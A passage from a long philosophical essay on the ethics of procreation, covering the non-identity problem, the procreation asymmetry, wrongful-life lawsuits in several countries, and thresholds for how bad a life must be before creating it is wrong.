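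Part of the outrage is easy to explain. The couple break a parental duty by handing the child over, since this makes him far worse off than keeping him would. It is harder to explain why the earlier act of signing the contract and conceiving seems wrong. To isolate that act, suppose that after the birth the couple can do nothing to keep the child out of slavery.

Kavka's case may have a solution that Parfit's lacks. In *Creating Human Beings*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) follow the philosopher Melinda Roberts in distinguishing cases where the parents could not have given this child a better life from cases where they had a very small chance of doing so. The girl in Parfit's case had no chance, but Kavka's couple had a tiny one, since they might have refused the contract and still happened to conceive with the same egg and sperm. Suppose that, before they decide, any particular child has a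 one in a hundred million chance of existing, whether they sign or refuse. Signing then doesn't improve his chance of existing, but it ensures that he will be a slave if he does exist. Judged by his prospects beforehand, the contract is worse for him, so he has a complaint.

This reply doesn't help with the girl's case, or with anyone deciding whether to delay a birth by months or years, because the egg is gone by then. Most decisions to delay a birth with contraception are like hers.

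### Worse, but not for anyone

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong without wronging anybody. He proposed that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people are worse off is worse, even if the people are different. On this principle, the girl should wait because it would be better to have a child with a good start than a different child with a bad one. Philosophers call such principles impersonal because they compare outcomes without regard to who gains or loses.

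The principle fits her case well, but it implies that she did not owe the duty to her son. If Parfit is right, her son can agree that she should have waited, but he cannot complain that she wronged him. Mill would then be right that parents can have a duty not to have a child, but wrong to call breaching it a crime against the child.

Parfit's principle also covers only same-number choices, in which the same number of people will exist whatever is chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) contrasts two women. Marie is taking a drug that would give any child she conceives now a withered arm, but the drug will be out of her body in three months. Sri has a genetic condition that would give any child of hers a serious cognitive disability. The principle gives Marie a reason to wait, but it doesn't apply to Sri, because she can only choose between having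 a child with the disability and having no child.

Extending the principle to Sri's choice is difficult. The simplest way is to prefer whichever outcome contains more total well-being. Suppose a couple can have two children at a level of 50 each or eleven at a level of 10 each, where anything above zero is worth living. The totals are 100 and 110, so on this view the couple should have the eleven worse-off children. On a large scale, the same reasoning implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is awkward for the procreative duty because a reason against having worse-off children becomes a reason to have many of them.

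Using the average instead avoids this, but it forbids a couple from having a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. A third proposal sets a critical level above zero and counts any life below it as a loss. If the level is 20, a child at 10 counts as minus 10, so there is a reason not to have that child even if the alternative is no child. But then twenty children at 15 count as minus 100 in total, while one child at minus 50, whose life is not worth living, counts as only minus 70. The proposal therefore implies that it would be better to create the one miserable child than the twenty whose lives are worth living, which is very hard to believe.

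DeGrazia and Millum object to purely impersonal theories for another reason. If only the amount of well-being matters, killing a flourishing twenty-year-old is no worse than using contraception to avoid having a child who would have flourished just as much. They prefer a mixed view, where effects on particular people matter a great deal and impersonal effects matter somewhat. In their example, a woman has an infection that would give a child conceived now mild cognitive impairment and episodes of pain. If clearing it would take a year and the women in her family reach menopause early, she may decide not to wait. They think any nontrivial reason for going ahead can be enough, because nobody is the victim. But even on their view, a woman who could wait three months on the pill should do so if she has no particular reason not to.

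### Harm without comparison

Other philosophers think the girl's son does have a complaint, so they deny that a victim must be worse off than he would otherwise have been. One such view, a version of which Elizabeth Harman defends, is that harming someone means putting him in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability, whatever the alternative was. On this view, parents who conceive a child with a painful disease cause him pain, and that counts against what they do even if his life is good overall.

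Surgeons also cause pain and leave scars, so defenders of the view need to explain when such harms are wrong. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg compared creating a child with a burdened but worthwhile life to breaking someone's leg while saving him from death. He thought a greater good justifies the harm in both cases. Seana Shiffrin replied in 1999 that the rescuer harms a person to save him from something worse, whereas nothing bad would have happened to the child if his parents had not conceived him. They impose harms on him to give him what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit.

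In one of Shiffrin's examples, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. The gold may more than make up for the injury, but the donor has still harmed you without asking. We don't normally allow people to injure others without their consent just to make them richer, even when the injured are sure to be glad of it afterwards. A child cannot consent to being conceived, so Shiffrin concluded that having children is morally more troubling than most people think.

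Shiffrin's view may be too troubling, because every life contains some pain, illness and eventually death. If parents may never impose harm for the sake of a pure benefit, nobody may have children. A defender of Shiffrin can reply that the harms in a life count against creating it without always ruling it out. The girl of fourteen would then have more to justify than a woman of thirty whose child will have an ordinary share of troubles. But the defender still needs to say what justifies an ordinary birth, and if it is the good in the child's life, this position differs little from Feinberg's.

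One could also doubt whether life is a benefit in the ordinary sense, since the child is no better off than he would otherwise have been. This objection counts against Feinberg's view at least as much as Shiffrin's, because if life is no benefit, the parents can't point to any benefit to the child that offsets the harms.

Another way to avoid condemning every birth is to count a life as harmful only if it falls below some normal level of well-being. This singles out the births people worry about, but its judgments depend on what counts as normal.

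### Rights that the child is bound to have violated

James Woodward argued in 1986 that a person can have a complaint about an act even when it leaves him no worse off, or even better off. His example is an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves the man's life, but the agent has still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Everyone also has a right not to be a slave. Kavka's couple conceive a child knowing that this right will be violated, so the child has a complaint even though he would otherwise never have existed.

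Parfit replied that the child may waive the right. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient in urgent need may violate the patient's right not to be cut open, but we assume the patient would agree, so we don't think the surgeon did wrong. If the slave child is glad to be alive, perhaps he would agree too. But the patient would agree because the operation is better for him than any alternative. The slave child may be glad to be alive and still object to being a slave.

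The rights view also seems to condemn people who have done nothing outrageous. A couple who are themselves slaves and cannot escape also know that their child's rights will be violated, because any child of theirs will be a slave. Few people would say that they ought to remain childless. Some philosophers answer that the first couple act wrongly because they exploit their child, profiting unfairly from him, which the enslaved couple do not do.

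Another explanation is that the two couples would have to give up very different things to avoid the violation. Kavka's couple could refuse the contract and have a free child, losing only $50,000 that they had no right to earn that way. The enslaved couple could avoid it only by never having children. There may be a reason against conceiving in both cases, but a duty only in the first. The same distinction would matter for parents too poor to give a child everything he has a right to. If they could do so after waiting two years, they may have a duty to wait, but it doesn't follow that people who will always be poor must remain childless.

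Another objection is that parents have a right to have children. DeGrazia and Millum base this right on people's control over their own bodies, and they hold that it does not extend to acts that wrong others. So a couple cannot appeal to the right to show that they did not wrong their child, because they cannot know that the right covers their decision until they have shown this.

### What a parent owes as a parent

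The philosopher David Velleman also thinks the girl violates a right, but one that belongs to children in particular. In *Persons in Prospect* (2008), he holds that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that being born to a fourteen-year-old is not good enough. He thinks parents put a child in a predicament by creating him, but neither harm nor benefit him. Human beings can flourish only by acquiring abilities they are not born with. This takes years of help from others, and they suffer if they fail.

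Velleman compares parents to someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool. Everyone nearby ought to help, but the person who pushed the child has the main duty to rescue him, and should have considered beforehand whether he was willing and able to do so. Velleman thinks the procreative duty comes partly from the parental duty that having a child creates, so someone who risks acquiring a duty she cannot carry out has already done wrong.

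Velleman answers Parfit's point about waiver by arguing that the mother can regret having had a child at fourteen and still be thankful for her son. She regrets the event as a case of having a child at that age, but she loves a particular boy she knows. Her son can take both attitudes to his own birth and say, "I'm glad that I was born, but you were wrong to have a child". His gladness does not excuse her, because neither his love for himself nor hers for him was a reason to conceive him. Before he existed, she could choose only to have a child, not to have him in particular.

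For the same reason, Velleman doubts that "a life worth living" has any clear meaning when people are deciding whether to have a child. If it means a life worth continuing, it is the wrong standard for parents, who are deciding whether to start one. If it means a life the person would not regret, nearly every life would qualify, because people become attached to their own existence. He finds it rather cruel to bring people into lives they are forced to be thankful for.

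This explains well how someone can be glad of his life and still blame his parents. It is less clear that the girl has wronged her son in particular. Velleman writes that she slights the importance of human life, and that her son merely turns out to be the human being involved. He compares her to people who save money on public safety and so show disregard for whoever later dies. But those people leave a healthy victim worse off. If the girl's fault is that she cared too little about human life in general, her duty looks much like Parfit's impersonal one.

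Velleman's standard is also demanding, and not entirely consistent. He first requires that a child's circumstances be good enough, but later writes that we are obliged to have "those children to whom we can give the best start". By the second standard, a comfortable couple who would be slightly better prepared in three years do wrong by having a child now. He also thinks a child needs to know and grow up with its biological parents, which would rule out most conception with donated sperm or eggs, though he admits he cannot derive this from moral principles.

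David Wasserman looks instead at why people have a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2005 that parents may create a child with an impairment if their reasons concern the good of that child, even if they could have had another child whose life would go better. Kavka's couple fail this test because they want the money. The girl fails if she wants a baby to keep a boyfriend, but she may pass if she looks forward to helping a child grow up well.

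This makes it hard to say, as most people would, that she should wait whatever her motives. A girl with the best of intentions still gives her son a bad start, and a couple who have a child to please their parents may raise him very well. Parents' reasons seem to matter more to whether they are to blame than to whether the birth was wrong. Wasserman's view is more convincing for people like Sri who cannot have a better-off child, because it does not treat disability as a decisive objection to having a child they mean to love and look after.

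### Accepting that nobody does wrong

A few philosophers keep all three claims and give up the judgment that the girl should have waited. Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, argues that things have value only for people who exist, so parents can owe nothing to someone they have not yet created. He reports that the first wrongful-life suit to reach Israel's Supreme Court, in 1986, gave him a real test case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Heyd also holds that it makes no sense to compare a person's life with never having existed. No child can therefore be worse off for having been conceived, even one whose life is nothing but pain. Heyd thinks ordinary ethics does not apply to the choice to conceive such a child, so the choice is neither wrong nor permissible.

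Most people will find this conclusion harder to believe than any of the claims that led to it. Conceiving a child who one knows will live for two years in agony is surely a moral matter. David Boonin defends a more moderate version in work from 2008 and 2014. He absolves parents only when the child's life is no worse than no life at all, so he can condemn them for creating a life not worth living.

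Boonin also tries to explain why we think the girl does wrong. When someone is badly off because of what another person did, he has usually been made worse off by it. We find it hard to keep in mind that the girl's son is an exception, so we react as if she had injured him. This explanation may be true of people new to the problem, but it is less plausible for philosophers who have thought about it for forty years and still believe she should wait.

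Neither view frees parents from duties to other people. The girl's parents may have to raise the child, and his siblings may have less because of him. Heyd gives the example of someone who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Burying the glass is wrong even if it changes which child he has, because it may injure a neighbour's child. Malthus's concern for wages and Mill's second ground also still apply, as far as the economics is sound, because they are about people who exist anyway.

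Other people are glad to give up the judgment because they worry that calling it wrong to have a disabled child insults disabled people. Adrienne Asch argued that ending a pregnancy to avoid having a disabled child communicates that "disability is so terrible it warrants not being alive". The objection has less force against contraception, and very little against waiting to conceive. Marie can wait three months because she would rather her child had two good arms, without believing that people with one good arm are better off dead. The objection is still a good reason to be careful about which conditions count as making a life bad.

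### Wrongful-life suits

Courts have met the same puzzle in wrongful-life suits, in which disabled children sue doctors or laboratories whose carelessness led to their birth. Courts have accepted wrongful-birth suits, which the parents bring, much more readily. Damages for negligence normally aim to put a person where she would have been if the defendant had taken proper care, but in that case these children would never have existed.

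*Turpin v. Sortini*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1982, concerned two sisters. In 1976 a hearing specialist examined the elder, Hope, and reported that her hearing was normal, but she was totally deaf from a hereditary condition. Her parents relied on the report and conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also born deaf. They alleged that they would not have conceived Joy if they had known of Hope's condition.

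The court refused to compensate Joy for being born deaf. It declined to hold that life is always better than no life, noting that California law already let terminally ill adults refuse life-prolonging treatment. But it held that nobody could rationally determine whether Joy was worse off than if she had never existed, or put a price on the difference. It let her claim the extraordinary costs of teaching, training and hearing equipment because it considered it illogical for only her parents to recover them.

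Justice Mosk, dissenting, thought it inconsistent to allow damages for Joy's extraordinary costs but not for her suffering, and he had a point. Her costs are extraordinary only in comparison with those of a hearing child, and the court had ruled out that comparison for her suffering. The majority's solution makes more sense as a way to get her the help she needed than as an answer to whether anyone had injured her. In *Walker by Pizano v. Mart* (1990), the Supreme Court of Arizona counted at least twenty states that had considered such claims. Only the highest courts of California, New Jersey and Washington had allowed limited recovery.

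In 1980 a lower court in California suggested that a child might be able to sue parents who went ahead with a pregnancy knowing that the child would be seriously impaired. The legislature responded by barring all suits in which a child claims that a parent should not have conceived it or allowed it to be born. It wanted to remove any financial pressure on people to avoid having disabled children.

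Alexia Harriton's disabilities were much worse than Joy Turpin's. In *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), heard by the High Court of Australia, the parties agreed that Alexia's mother had a fever and a rash in early pregnancy in 1980, and that a doctor negligently assured her that it was not rubella. With proper advice, her mother would have ended the pregnancy. Alexia was born blind, deaf and intellectually disabled, with spasticity, and will need constant care all her life.

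The judges rejected her claim by six to one (*Wrongful life claims*, *Medical Journal of Australia*). According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, Justice Crennan's leading judgment held that such a child can never prove the damage that a negligence claim requires, because nobody can compare a life with non-existence. The majority also thought that allowing these suits would be bad legal policy. Stretton (2006), in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, argues that neither ground justified the decision. Justice Kirby, who dissented, objected to the term "wrongful life". He wrote that a child who sues is claiming that the defendant's negligence led to her present suffering, not that her existence is wrongful or that her life should end.

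The majority's view of the comparison resembles Heyd's and applies even to lives not worth living. But a judge can refuse damages without denying that someone acted wrongly, because courts need a loss they can measure. A couple deciding whether to conceive can have a reason not to even if the loss can't be measured.

The English case of Evie Toombes is much closer to Parfit's example, because proper advice would have led her mother to wait. 39 Essex Chambers' *Toombes v Mitchell*, a barristers' summary of the case, reports that her mother had been on the contraceptive pill and went to her doctor, Philip Mitchell, in February 2001, mainly to ask how long to wait before trying to conceive. She asked about folic acid, which reduces the risk of spina bifida and similar defects, and he told her that she didn't need supplements if she ate well. She conceived soon afterwards, and Evie was born that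 November with a defect of the spinal cord that severely limits her mobility. If her mother had waited some weeks while she took folic acid, she would have had a genetically different child.

In the High Court case *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020), Mitchell's lawyers argued that Evie's claim was for wrongful life, which an Act of 1976 had ruled out for births in England. Mrs Justice Lambert disagreed. For negligence during pregnancy, the Act requires that the child would otherwise have been born without the disability, but it sets no such condition for events before conception. The Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, had thought that a child with syphilis should be able to claim if someone's fault had caused the intercourse that produced him, even though he would not otherwise have existed. Lambert held that Evie was likewise claiming for her disability, not her existence, and that the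 relevant event was her parents' intercourse while her mother was short of folic acid.

At the trial in December 2021, Judge Coe believed the mother's account of the appointment and found for Evie. NHS Resolution's *Case of Note* describes Evie as a para-rider, author and campaigner on hidden disabilities, so her life is worth living. She won even though she would never have existed without the doctor's mistake.

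Lambert reached this result by interpreting a statute, not by solving the non-identity problem. Under the limit she set, a child has no claim if the parents conceived after careless reassurance about their genes and could not have had a healthy child in any circumstances. Joy Turpin might therefore have lost in England. Lambert's distinction comes close to the one between Marie, who could have had a healthy child by waiting, and Sri, who could not. However, the Act excludes a child's own mother from liability, so it does not enforce a procreative duty against mothers.

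### Which lives the replies cover

The replies differ most about a couple who will only ever be able to give a child a life that is bad by present standards. The table leaves out effects on other people and the burden on the parents.

| Reply | A better-off child is possible later | Only a poor but worthwhile life is possible | Only a life not worth living is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's same-number principle | Wait | No answer | No answer |
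| Greatest total well-being | Wait | Reason to have the child | Avoid |
| Critical level | Wait | Avoid if below the level | Avoid |
| Harm without comparison (Shiffrin) | Reason to wait | Reason to avoid, as with every birth | Avoid |
| Rights (Woodward) | Wait if a right would be violated | Reason to avoid if a right would be violated | Avoid |
| Good enough circumstances (Velleman) | Wait | Avoid if not good enough | Avoid |
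| Parents' reasons (Wasserman) | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons | Avoid |
| No wrong if life is worth living (Boonin) | No duty | No duty | Avoid |
| No duty to the unconceived (Heyd) | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Boonin's view supports only a duty to avoid lives not worth living, and Heyd's does not support even that. Most of the other views can explain why the girl of fourteen should wait, so they support a duty to avoid lives that are bad by present standards when the parent could have a better-off child later. Parfit's principle does this most simply, because it doesn't depend on her son being a victim or on anyone deciding how good a life must be.

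There is much less support for a duty to have no child at all when the child's life would be poor but worth living. Shiffrin's argument would also count against having nearly any child. Velleman's view, the critical level and most versions of the rights view depend on a line between lives that are good enough and lives that are not, so they are only as convincing as that line.

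## Whether anyone loses when a child is not conceived

Couples who use contraception to avoid creating a bad life usually give up the chance of creating a good one too, because they seldom know which kind of life their child would have. In the argument for the duty, the misery they prevent counts but the happiness they prevent does not. That is fair only if nobody loses anything when a child who would have been happy is never conceived.

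### The two halves of the asymmetry

*Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) answers the stock objection that utilitarianism obliges people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be happy on balance. Narveson later said the paper's main point was that utilitarians need only make people happy, not make happy people. In one example, a king tells the people of Fervia that their happiness is about to increase, because a city of very happy Martians will join the country. Average happiness will rise, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. A happy baby likewise raises the average without making anyone happier than before, and the baby has no earlier state to improve on.

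Narveson thought that couples have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. He argued that people break a duty only if there is someone they have failed. If Jones has no son, there is no son he has failed to make happy. But if the Smiths have a child with a painful hereditary disease, there is someone whose suffering they could have prevented. Narveson also expected the child of a jobless couple in a slum to be miserable, but many such children have lives worth living.

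McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named this view "the Asymmetry". Philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry, and it has two halves:

1. If a person's life would not be worth living, that is a strong moral reason not to create that person.
2. If a person's life would be worth living, that is no moral reason to create that person.

Both halves of the asymmetry concern only the child's own well-being. Parents may have other reasons to want a child, and creating a happy person may be admirable without being a duty. Poor but worthwhile lives come under the second half, so the asymmetry gives no reason for or against creating them.

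Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, explains why it is hard to hold both that people's misery would be a reason not to create them and that their happiness would be no reason to create them. If people who will exist only if we create them do not matter morally, their misery is no reason not to create them. If they do matter, their happiness seems to be a reason to create them.

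### Complaints need someone to complain

One defence starts from the idea that an act is wrong only if someone who exists at some time could complain of it. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years, and another that would create Eve, who would be happy for 60 years. On this view, creating Zeke is wrong because he will exist and have a complaint, but not creating Eve isn't wrong because she will never exist to complain.

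The main objection is that if you create Eve, she will exist and may be grateful. If Zeke's complaint counts before he exists, it is unclear why Eve's gratitude doesn't. As Aaron (2023) observes in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, the defence assumes that we have moral reason to avoid complaints but none to promote gratefulness. Defenders can reply that people do wrong by giving others grounds for complaint, not by failing to earn their thanks. This is plausible, but close to what they set out to prove. The defence also cannot explain why Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl should wait to have a child, because her son has a life worth living and so no complaint about his birth.

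### Frick's comparison with promises

Narveson asked whether a duty to keep promises means that we must make as many promises as possible. Frick builds a full defence on this comparison in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). Someone who cannot walk your dog tomorrow has a reason not to promise to, but if she can walk it, the fact that she would keep her word does not give her a reason to promise.

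Frick explains both judgments by a single conditional reason: if you make a promise, keep it. You can comply by keeping a promise or by never making one. He proposes a parallel reason for procreation: if you create a person, make sure that the person's life is at least worth living. A childless couple complies with this reason as fully as a couple whose child has a life worth living. If any child a couple had would be irredeemably miserable, they can comply only by not having one.

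Frick also argues that reasons to benefit people must be conditional in this way. People's well-being matters because people matter, and they matter because of properties such as the ability to choose their own ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so there is nothing to regret in their missing happiness, whereas a miserable person exists and matters.

Critics object that Frick builds the asymmetry into the conditional reason. "If you create someone, make the life worth living" is logically equivalent to "do not both create someone and fail to make the life worth living". *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this requirement is purely negative, since it gives us reason to avoid bad results but never to want good ones. *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) concludes that Frick needs a further,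 unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the original. The comparison with promises is also weakest where Frick most needs it, because a kept promise seems to add nothing valuable that was missing before the promise was made, while a happy life seems good for the person who lives it.

### Earl's distinction between beginning and finishing

Earl thinks the puzzle comes from using "create" too loosely. In his example, a doctor tells Anjali that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, to find out what it is like to discover she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester as planned. She may have acted badly, but nobody has suffered a miserable life. Earl concludes that a child's future misery is a reason not to finish creating the child, and that a child's future happiness is no reason to begin creating one.

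This removes the dilemma for anyone who thinks a person begins to exist at conception or early in pregnancy. The parents have a reason to stop only once someone exists whose misery they would prevent, and they have no reason to begin while no one yet exists to benefit.

The main objection to Earl's view is a case he discusses himself. A dying scientist can switch on a machine that will combine a sperm and an egg and gestate the child until birth. The child's life would not be worth living, and nobody else knows about the machine, so nobody could stop it. On Earl's view, the child's misery gives the scientist no reason to leave the machine off. Earl accepts this, but adds that switching it on might be wrong for other reasons, such as the needless suffering it would add to the world, and says the case is too unrealistic to settle much.

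But a couple who would not end a pregnancy, or who have no access to abortion, are in much the same position as the scientist. Once they conceive, nobody will stop the process. If Earl is right, their child's future misery gives them no direct reason to use contraception, so his defence of the asymmetry undermines the duty at the stage when contraception could prevent the misery. Earl also grants that consistency favours accepting a strong moral reason to finish creating a child who would be happy, though he thinks a woman's other reasons or rights may outweigh it or exempt her from it.

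### Counting happiness in favour

Total utilitarians reject the second half of the asymmetry and treat a happy life as a reason to create someone. McMahan now rejects it too, but more cautiously. *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan 2024) replies to Christopher Belshaw, who defends the asymmetry and concludes that, for the child's sake, people should not have children at all. Belshaw holds that suffering always gives a reason to prevent it, but that pleasure gives a reason to produce it only if someone already wants it. On his view, a baby cannot want its future, so its later pleasures do not make up for its pains, and it would be better, considering the baby alone, to end its life.

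McMahan objects that a pleasure is good for a person whether or not that person wanted it beforehand. He imagines a woman who must take a medicine for six weeks before conceiving, or her child will have almost no sense of smell and enjoy food less. Most people think that she should wait, but all she gains by waiting is a child with more pleasure in its life, which Belshaw does not count. McMahan proposes a weaker asymmetry, in which four reasons concerning harms and benefits of equal size run from strongest to weakest:

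1. not to harm someone who exists anyway
2. not to cause a harm by creating the person who suffers it
3. to benefit someone who exists anyway
4. to provide a benefit by creating the person who enjoys it

If McMahan is right, there is a moral reason to conceive a happy child, and even a weak reason can affect whether a couple has a duty to use contraception. In the earlier worked example, a couple who wanted no child had that duty because contraception prevented 30.6 units of expected misery and burdened them by only 5. But their child had a four-in-five chance of a good life. If the good life would be as good as the bad one would be bad, contraception also prevents 122.4 units of expected happiness. Leaving aside the burden of raising a child they did not want, the duty disappears if happiness counts for more than about 21 per cent as much as misery. McMahan gives no figure for how much weaker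 the reason to create happiness is.

He admits that his view has awkward results. On his view, the reason to have a happy child rather than none should be stronger than the reason to have a happy child rather than a less happy one, but most people believe the opposite. His view may also imply, like the critical-level view, that creating enough people with barely worthwhile lives is worse than creating one miserable person. Earl adds that if a child's happiness counts in favour of having the child, then people who use contraception without considering the happy child they might have had are overlooking a moral reason. It seems absurd to criticise them for that.

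Whether most people accept the asymmetry is less clear than philosophers often assume. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, discusses two surveys by Dean Spears, with 418 respondents in all, about a couple deciding whether to have a third child. Nearly three-quarters of respondents called a very happy life an ethical reason to have the child and a very unhappy one a reason not to. Only about one in seven gave the asymmetric answers, counting the unhappy life as a reason but not the happy one. Aaron objects that learning the child would be very happy may only have removed a worry that the child would be ill, or suggested that the rest of the family would be happier. When Spears asked about lives on a scale from 0 to 10, no more than about 47 per cent counted even the best as a reason to have the child.

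### Benatar's case against every birth

The philosopher David Benatar rejects the asymmetry's implication that creating a happy person is harmless. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, however good the life. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but he thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person's pains therefore make existing worse than never existing, and their pleasures give it no real advantage. Benatar thinks this explains why people have a duty to avoid creating miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. He concludes that they have a duty not to have children at all.

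Benatar's argument depends on treating pain and pleasure differently when nobody exists. But if the absence of pain can be good for the sake of someone who would have suffered, the absence of pleasure could be bad for the sake of someone who would have enjoyed it. Even if the absence of pleasure is merely not bad, its presence is good, which seems better. Benatar replies by comparing Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, with Healthy, who cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick but gives him no advantage over Healthy. However, quick recovery is valuable only because it remedies illness, and most pleasures do not remedy anything.

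### A 90 per cent chance of a good life

Suppose that a couple's child would have a 90 per cent chance of a good life and a 10 per cent chance of a miserable one. If the good life is worth 100 and the miserable one minus 100, the expected happiness is 90 and the expected misery is 10. Considering only the child, the views give these results:

| View | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
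| Happiness counts fully | 90 | 10 | Reason to conceive |
| Happiness counts a quarter as much as misery | 22.5 | 10 | Weaker reason to conceive |
| Only complaints count | 0 | 10 | Reason not to conceive |
| Conditional reasons | 0 | 10 | Reason not to conceive |
| Beginning and finishing, before conception | 0 | 0 | No reason either way |
| Beginning and finishing, after conception | 90 | 10 | Reason to continue |
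| Existence is always a harm | 0 | More than 10 | Duty not to conceive |

The last view counts more than 10 against conceiving because even a good life contains some pain.

Under a strict asymmetry, lowering the risk never reverses the result. If the chance of misery is one in a thousand, the expected misery falls to 0.1, but the child's likely happiness still has no weight. Since every pregnancy carries some such risk, nearly all procreation is wrong under the strict asymmetry unless the parents' own interests can outweigh the expected misery. Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, accepted much the same conclusion, that it is morally preferable not to have children as far as the potential child's well-being is concerned.

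Most defenders of the asymmetry try to avoid this by giving happiness a more limited role. According to Aaron, Frick thinks the good things in a life can weaken the reasons against creating it without being reasons to create it. Pummer similarly holds that a child's happiness can permit parents to conceive without requiring them to. He compares this to a rescuer who could save a stranger only by losing both legs. The rescuer's interest in keeping their legs permits refusal but does not require it. He thinks a 99 per cent chance of a happy life can justify a 1 per cent risk of a miserable one in the same way.

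If this proposal works, couples who do not want a child can use contraception without depriving a child of anything, and those who do want one may take some risk that its life will be bad. Earl considers a similar proposal, that happiness can cancel misery without giving a reason to create anyone, and finds it ad hoc. Pummer's rescue case shows that, outside procreation, a consideration can make an act permissible without making it required. But the legs at stake in that case are the rescuer's own, whereas parents would be appealing to someone else's happiness.

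When a couple's chance of having a child with a miserable life is 10 per cent, the 90 per cent chance of a good life may not belong to the child who would suffer. If the risk is of an injury at birth, the same child could have either life and might reasonably accept the gamble. If the risk is of a genetic disease that depends on which sperm meets which egg, the miserable child never had a chance of being happy, because the happy child would be somebody else. Pummer thinks happiness in other lives can justify some suffering, but less easily than happiness in the sufferer's own life. So a 10 per cent risk of genetic disease may be harder to justify than a 10 per cent risk of an equally bad injury.

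## How bad a life must be before creating it is wrong

To weigh the risk of creating a bad life, couples need some idea of how bad is too bad. Philosophers have proposed at least four thresholds. The lowest rules out only lives not worth living, while under the highest, parents should have the child they expect to have the best life. Three imagined children illustrate how much the thresholds differ.

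One child is born with Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells. A baby with the most common form develops normally for about six months, then gradually loses the ability to sit, swallow and see, and dies at about four. Another child is born into extreme poverty, which the World Bank currently defines as living on less than three dollars a day. The family often runs short of food and has no clean water or clinic nearby. A third child is born deaf, in a rich country, to loving parents who can afford to raise her.

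### A life not worth living

*When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* examines Feinberg's strict version of the lowest threshold. He thought that parents wrong a child by having it if every interest it could ever develop is "doomed to defeat". Since an infant cannot judge its own life, he imagined an advocate who chooses on its behalf. Parents have wronged the child only if reason requires, and does not merely allow, the advocate to prefer non-existence.

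Feinberg set the threshold no higher because a child who is glad to be alive regards never having been born as worse. If the child claimed that his mother had wronged him by having him, he would be saying that she owed him that worse alternative. Like Parfit, Feinberg still thought that a mother acts wrongly if she could easily have waited and had a healthier child, even though she wrongs nobody in particular.

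Very few lives are bad enough to fail his test. Steinbock and McClamrock point out that the life of a child born into slavery passes, and so does the life of a child who will very probably starve in early childhood. They also discuss a case from the legal scholar John Robertson, in which a blind, deaf and profoundly intellectually disabled infant will spend a few years in a crib in a state institution. The infant is not in pain and has never known anything else. Robertson thought that simply being alive might be worth something to such a child. His view is hard to refute by looking only at the infant's own interests, yet hardly anyone would knowingly create such a life.

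### Ordinary chances

Mill's standard is usually stricter. He held that a child must have at least "the ordinary chances of a desirable existence", because parents act for somebody else.

Mill's standard gives odd results when societies differ. Suppose that 10 per cent of children in a poor village have desirable lives, compared with 95 per cent in a rich town. A village couple whose child has a 10 per cent chance of such a life give it the ordinary chances, but a town couple whose child has an 80 per cent chance do not. One could read Mill as also requiring that the ordinary chances be good, but then the word "ordinary" would no longer set the threshold. As he worded it, the standard is lower than a decent minimum in the village and may be higher than one in the town.

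### A decent minimum

Steinbock and McClamrock propose a principle of parental responsibility under which people should try not to have children unless they can give them at least a decent chance of a happy life. The principle applies only to people who can control their fertility, so reliable contraception extends it to more couples. They ask what reason anyone could give for creating a child whose life will be full of pain and severe limitation. No loving parent would be satisfied with the answer that the child will not actually long for death.

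Steinbock and McClamrock reply to Feinberg with an example that resembles Woodward's case of the airline agent. A district attorney frames an innocent man, who wins his appeal and becomes rich and famous by writing about it. The man is delighted with the outcome, but the attorney still treated him unfairly. The example does not show how good a child's prospects must be, and Steinbock and McClamrock accept that reasonable people can disagree about that.

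According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laura Purdy holds that people should not have children unless they can ensure them a decent life, and she counts clean water, nutritious food, shelter, education and medical care as basic prerequisites. The encyclopedia adds that, by this standard, creating many of the world's children, perhaps most, would have been wrong.

Huntington's disease is a hard case for any standard of a decent minimum. It usually begins between the ages of 35 and 50, with involuntary movements, memory loss and personality changes, and the decline lasts 15 to 20 years. A parent with the gene has a 50 per cent chance of passing it to each child. Purdy thinks people at high risk of passing it on should not have children, because they cannot offer them a normal opportunity for a good life. The singer Arlo Guthrie, whose father Woody died of the disease, had children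 without knowing whether he had inherited it. Steinbock and McClamrock imagine him reasoning that his own life had been very good, that he would not resent his parents even if he fell ill, and that he could give his children as good a chance as he had. Given what Guthrie knew, the risk to each child was 25 per cent, half his own, not the 50 per cent that Steinbock and McClamrock state. People who agree on these facts and accept the principle of a decent minimum still disagree about whether his children had a decent chance.

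### The best expected life

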